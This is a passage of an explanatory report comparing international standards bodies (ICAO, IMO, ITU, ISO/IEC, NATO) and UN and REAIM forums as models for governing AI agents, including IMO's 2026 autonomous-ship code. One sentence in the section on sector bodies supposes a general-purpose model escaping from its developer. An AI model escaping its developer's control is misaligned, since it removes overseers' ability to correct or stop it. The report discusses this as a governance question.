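At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), expert panels draft standards and a Council of 36 states adopts them on behalf of all 193 members. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and says a standard typically takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption.

A state can decline to follow an ICAO standard, but Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires it to notify ICAO. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* describes this duty, which does not extend to recommended practices. ICAO passes the notice on to the other members. They may then refuse to recognise certificates that fall short of the ICAO minimum, and a significant difference from a standard can raise questions in ICAO's safety audits, according to the training company Sassofia (2026). States cannot opt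 out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas.

Because states must notify differences in their rules, a foreign crew can look them up. But states cannot notify a disagreement that nobody has noticed. Before the Überlingen accident, two states could accept the same ICAO texts, interpret them differently and have nothing to notify.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had to change how it amends its treaties because states were too slow to respond. Amendments once usually needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties. None of the amendments IMO adopted to its main safety treaty, SOLAS, between 1966 and 1973 gathered enough acceptances to take effect. Under the new procedure, which IMO's *Conventions* calls tacit acceptance, a technical amendment to the present SOLAS treaty takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that together own at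 least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The process generally takes 18 to 24 months.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has no power to enforce its treaties. The state where a ship is registered inspects it and sets the penalties, and a port can detain a ship whose condition does not match its certificates. Detention probably matters more to a shipowner than a distant regulator's fine, because a detained ship earns nothing.

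The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, has a binding treaty on the use of radio frequencies, but its technical recommendations are voluntary. So are the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. A voluntary standard gains force when a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on suitable international standards. NATO's standardisation agreements depend on each ally to ratify the text, with reservations if it chooses, and then implement it.

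| Body | Members | Typical time | Who checks compliance | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 193 states | About two years to adoption, then some months | National regulators; ICAO audits the states | Exempt, but states must consider the safety of civil aircraft |
| IMO | 176 states | 18–24 months after adoption, plus drafting | State of registration and ports | Mostly exempt, but the collision regulations apply to warships |
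| ITU | 194 states; companies can also join | Often a year or more to draft a recommendation; radio treaty revised every three to four years | National radio regulators; nobody for most recommendations | Largely exempt |
| ISO and IEC | About 170 and 90 national bodies | Usually 18 months to three years to publish | Private certifiers, buyers and regulators | Armed forces may use the standards |
| NATO | 32 allies | Often several years | The allies themselves, partly through joint exercises | Covered |

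Only NATO writes standards specifically for military systems, and its members are allies, so rival militaries share few standards. The main exception is the collision regulations, which both Russian and American warships must follow on the high seas. But port inspectors cannot detain a foreign warship for breaking them.

### The code for autonomous ships

IMO has gone furthest in turning rules about people and autonomous machines into an international text. It adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, after nearly a decade of talks and trials. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), states can apply the code voluntarily from 1 July 2026, and IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would enter into force in January 2032.

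Several provisions of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) deal with misunderstandings between people and software. The navigation system should confirm to the ship's master that it has received the voyage plan correctly, as in a readback, and should not use the plan until the master has verified and approved it.

Other provisions would have helped the Zurich controller. Only one location should be able to control a ship at any time, and displays on board and ashore should show which one it is. The navigation system should coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands. An alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response, and each situation should trigger no more than one alert if practicable. A ship should also keep its records, including those of automated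 decisions, for at least 30 days.

The code leaves most of the exact wording and formats to others. Its section on interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to exchange messages and use them as intended, is one sentence with a request that designers ensure it. But for software, the code refers to an IEC series on digital interfaces for ships. This division of labour is sensible because IMO can make a goal binding while engineers at the IEC update the formats.

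The code does not apply to warships or other government ships on non-commercial service. It would therefore not cover crewless survey vessels working for a navy, like the gliders the *Bowditch* was recovering in 2016.

International bodies define even the word "agent" differently. In the IMO code, an agent is a human or software that performs or supervises control actions. In ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary that ISO and the IEC published in 2022, an "AI agent" is always automated. If a ship's log recorded that "agent 2 approved the turn", an investigator used to the ISO vocabulary might look for a software fault even though agent 2 was the ship's captain.

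### Other work on agents and human control

The IMO committee that adopted the code also approved a new radio system as an alternative to the current ship-tracking signal. It carries more data and adds authentication, which makes it harder to send false positions under another ship's name. IMO expects the change to take effect in January 2028. Authentication would at least let a navy that receives a message from an uncrewed craft establish who sent it.

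In aviation, ICAO's first operating standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from November 2026. They cover aircraft with a pilot on the ground, so they do not specify how a fully autonomous aircraft should answer an air traffic controller. ISO and the IEC published a specification in 2024 on how a person can take control of an automated AI system and hand it back.

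*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ITU's July summit in Geneva covered the security of AI agents and the testing of AI models. A workshop there built on the work of an ITU study group on benchmarks. This work is preparation for standards and does not provide a common language for agents. The protocols that companies use, MCP and A2A, come from an industry foundation, and governments have no vote on them.

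### What the United Nations and REAIM have produced

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries took part, and the next session is in New York in May 2027. The dialogue covers only non-military AI.

Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session on safe AI, proposed "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 meeting, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages. For AI agents, she also wanted verifiable identities, permissions that software can read and a reliable way to withdraw them. Her proposal appears in the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

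Another speaker at the session, Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys, said that "transparency" has roughly the same aim in ISO's standards and in the EU's AI Act, but that in practice ISO's version requires a model that people can explain, while the EU's requires evidence such as system logs. Infosys had tried using an AI model to match such rules but got only a rough first draft. Ahmed recommended comparing the specific duties beneath each term, which is slower but would catch differences that a glossary with one line per word would miss.

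The dialogue has not produced such a glossary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence from the co-chairs' summary: the promise and risks of AI, the gaps between countries, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation. The last includes "interoperable approaches", but the four areas don't include agreed terms or an incident-reporting scheme. A UN scheme could adapt the common framework for reporting AI incidents that the OECD published in February 2025, which has 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

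Military AI has its own series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. These texts encourage human responsibility, testing and the exchange of information, but they are statements of principle and provide no message format or contact that a navy could use to report an out-of-control drone.

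### One body, several bodies or small agreements

The best argument for one global body is that AI agents work across sectors. An agent that arranges a shipment may deal with a port, a bank, a customs office and an airline. If each sector defined "incident" or "authorised" differently, the agent's instructions could change meaning from one to the next. A single body could also give smaller countries a say, which they lack in talks between the United States and China.

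President Trump rejected global rules for AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, warning that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He acknowledged that the technology's harmful side needed careful management. President Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. In July, Xi had also argued for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

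China is setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish it. Without the United States, where most of the leading models come from, the organisation could agree on terms that many of the most widely used agents do not follow.

The American position leaves more room for technical standards than it may seem to. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes the United States as a leader in the IMO's talks on autonomous ships since 2018. A government can evidently oppose general rules for AI and still help write rules for ships that use it. This favours the sector bodies, which also have inspectors, accident investigators and a long record of how their wording is applied in practice.

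Sector bodies are still subject to political pressure. When the IMO was due to vote on a carbon price for shipping in October 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia led a successful effort to postpone the vote by a year. No sector body is responsible for a general-purpose model that escapes from its developer, so the US-China incident channel is needed.

Small agreements between rivals are the quickest to reach, but they multiply. If every pair among *n* states had its own agreement, there would be

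*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

of them. For the nine nuclear-armed states, that makes 36 agreements, possibly with 36 definitions of a serious incident. A common form that any pair could adopt would avoid much of this, and the pair could still decide privately when to use it.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied how confidence-building measures could be adapted to AI. Such measures let states begin by sharing contacts and information before they agree on what to prohibit. The United Nations already has a model in cybersecurity, a worldwide directory opened in May 2024 in which states name diplomatic and technical contacts for serious incidents. The UN sends these contacts test messages to check that somebody answers. Adding AI contacts would not require a definition of superintelligence. It would not make a government answer during a crisis, but repeated failures to reply to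 tests would warn other states.

### Whether standards can keep up

A common objection is that standards bodies are too slow for AI. The UN's scientific panel estimated in July that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued through ICAO's usual two years from proposal to adoption, capability would grow by a factor of

2^(24/7) ≈ 11 to 2^(24/4) = 64

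before the standard was adopted. A rule that described how current agents work would be out of date on arrival.

The objection is weaker for rules about meaning. "Climb" meant the same to a pilot after engineers replaced the software that issues it, and a good definition of "stop" should remain valid through many generations of agents. The IMO tried to make its code last by setting goals without specifying the technology. The drawback is that each government has to decide what meets a goal such as "adequate situational awareness", so two ships could hold valid certificates from different countries and still react differently to each other.

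Versioning helps when a rule has to change. Each message can include the edition of the standard it follows, as MCP requests now do. But two editions will be in use together for years, so a new edition should never give an old word a new meaning. The designers of TCAS followed this principle when they replaced "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". If they had redefined the old phrase instead, crews would have needed to know which version of the equipment they had in order to understand it.

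### Who writes them, and what happens when they are wrong

Standards also tend to suit the people who write them. Shipping states with large fleets have extra weight in IMO's procedure for objections, and companies that can afford to send engineers to committee meetings have more influence at ISO. The imbalance is larger in AI. Costa Rica's representative pointed out that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. She argued that countries with the most computing power also have the most say over which risks and languages developers test.

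A standard warning phrase that works in English may be ambiguous in Creole, and nobody will find out if none of the testers speak Creole. Paying for more delegates from developing countries would help, but only if those countries can also run tests. eTrade for all, a trade partnership led by a UN agency, reports that developing countries need help with AI evaluations and incident reporting.

The most serious objection is that a standard can spread one mistake to everyone. Suppose two systems built independently each misread 1% of messages. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same message with a probability of

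0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 messages. If both follow the same faulty definition, they will fail together whenever it applies, and neither can catch the other's error. The TCAS units over Überlingen were in this position, since both used the same condition for reversing an advisory and neither reversed.

A fault in a shared standard is easier to repair once someone finds it, because one correction can reach every user. But conformance tests can miss such faults, because they check only whether a product follows the text, and a product that faithfully reproduces a mistake in the text will pass. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, promotes a specification to a full internet standard only when at least two independent implementations work together in practice. This rule helps expose ambiguities, because programmers who have built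 from the same text without consulting each other often discover that a sentence has two meanings.

Joint exercises can extend this test to people. NATO's annual interoperability exercise lets allies find incompatibilities between their systems before they rely on them in an operation. The IMO plans an "experience-building phase" for its voluntary code before it writes the binding one. During that phase, it could have autonomous ships from different makers meet each other and a conventional ship while one of them simulates a fault. It could then ask the conventional ship's crew what they thought each signal meant.
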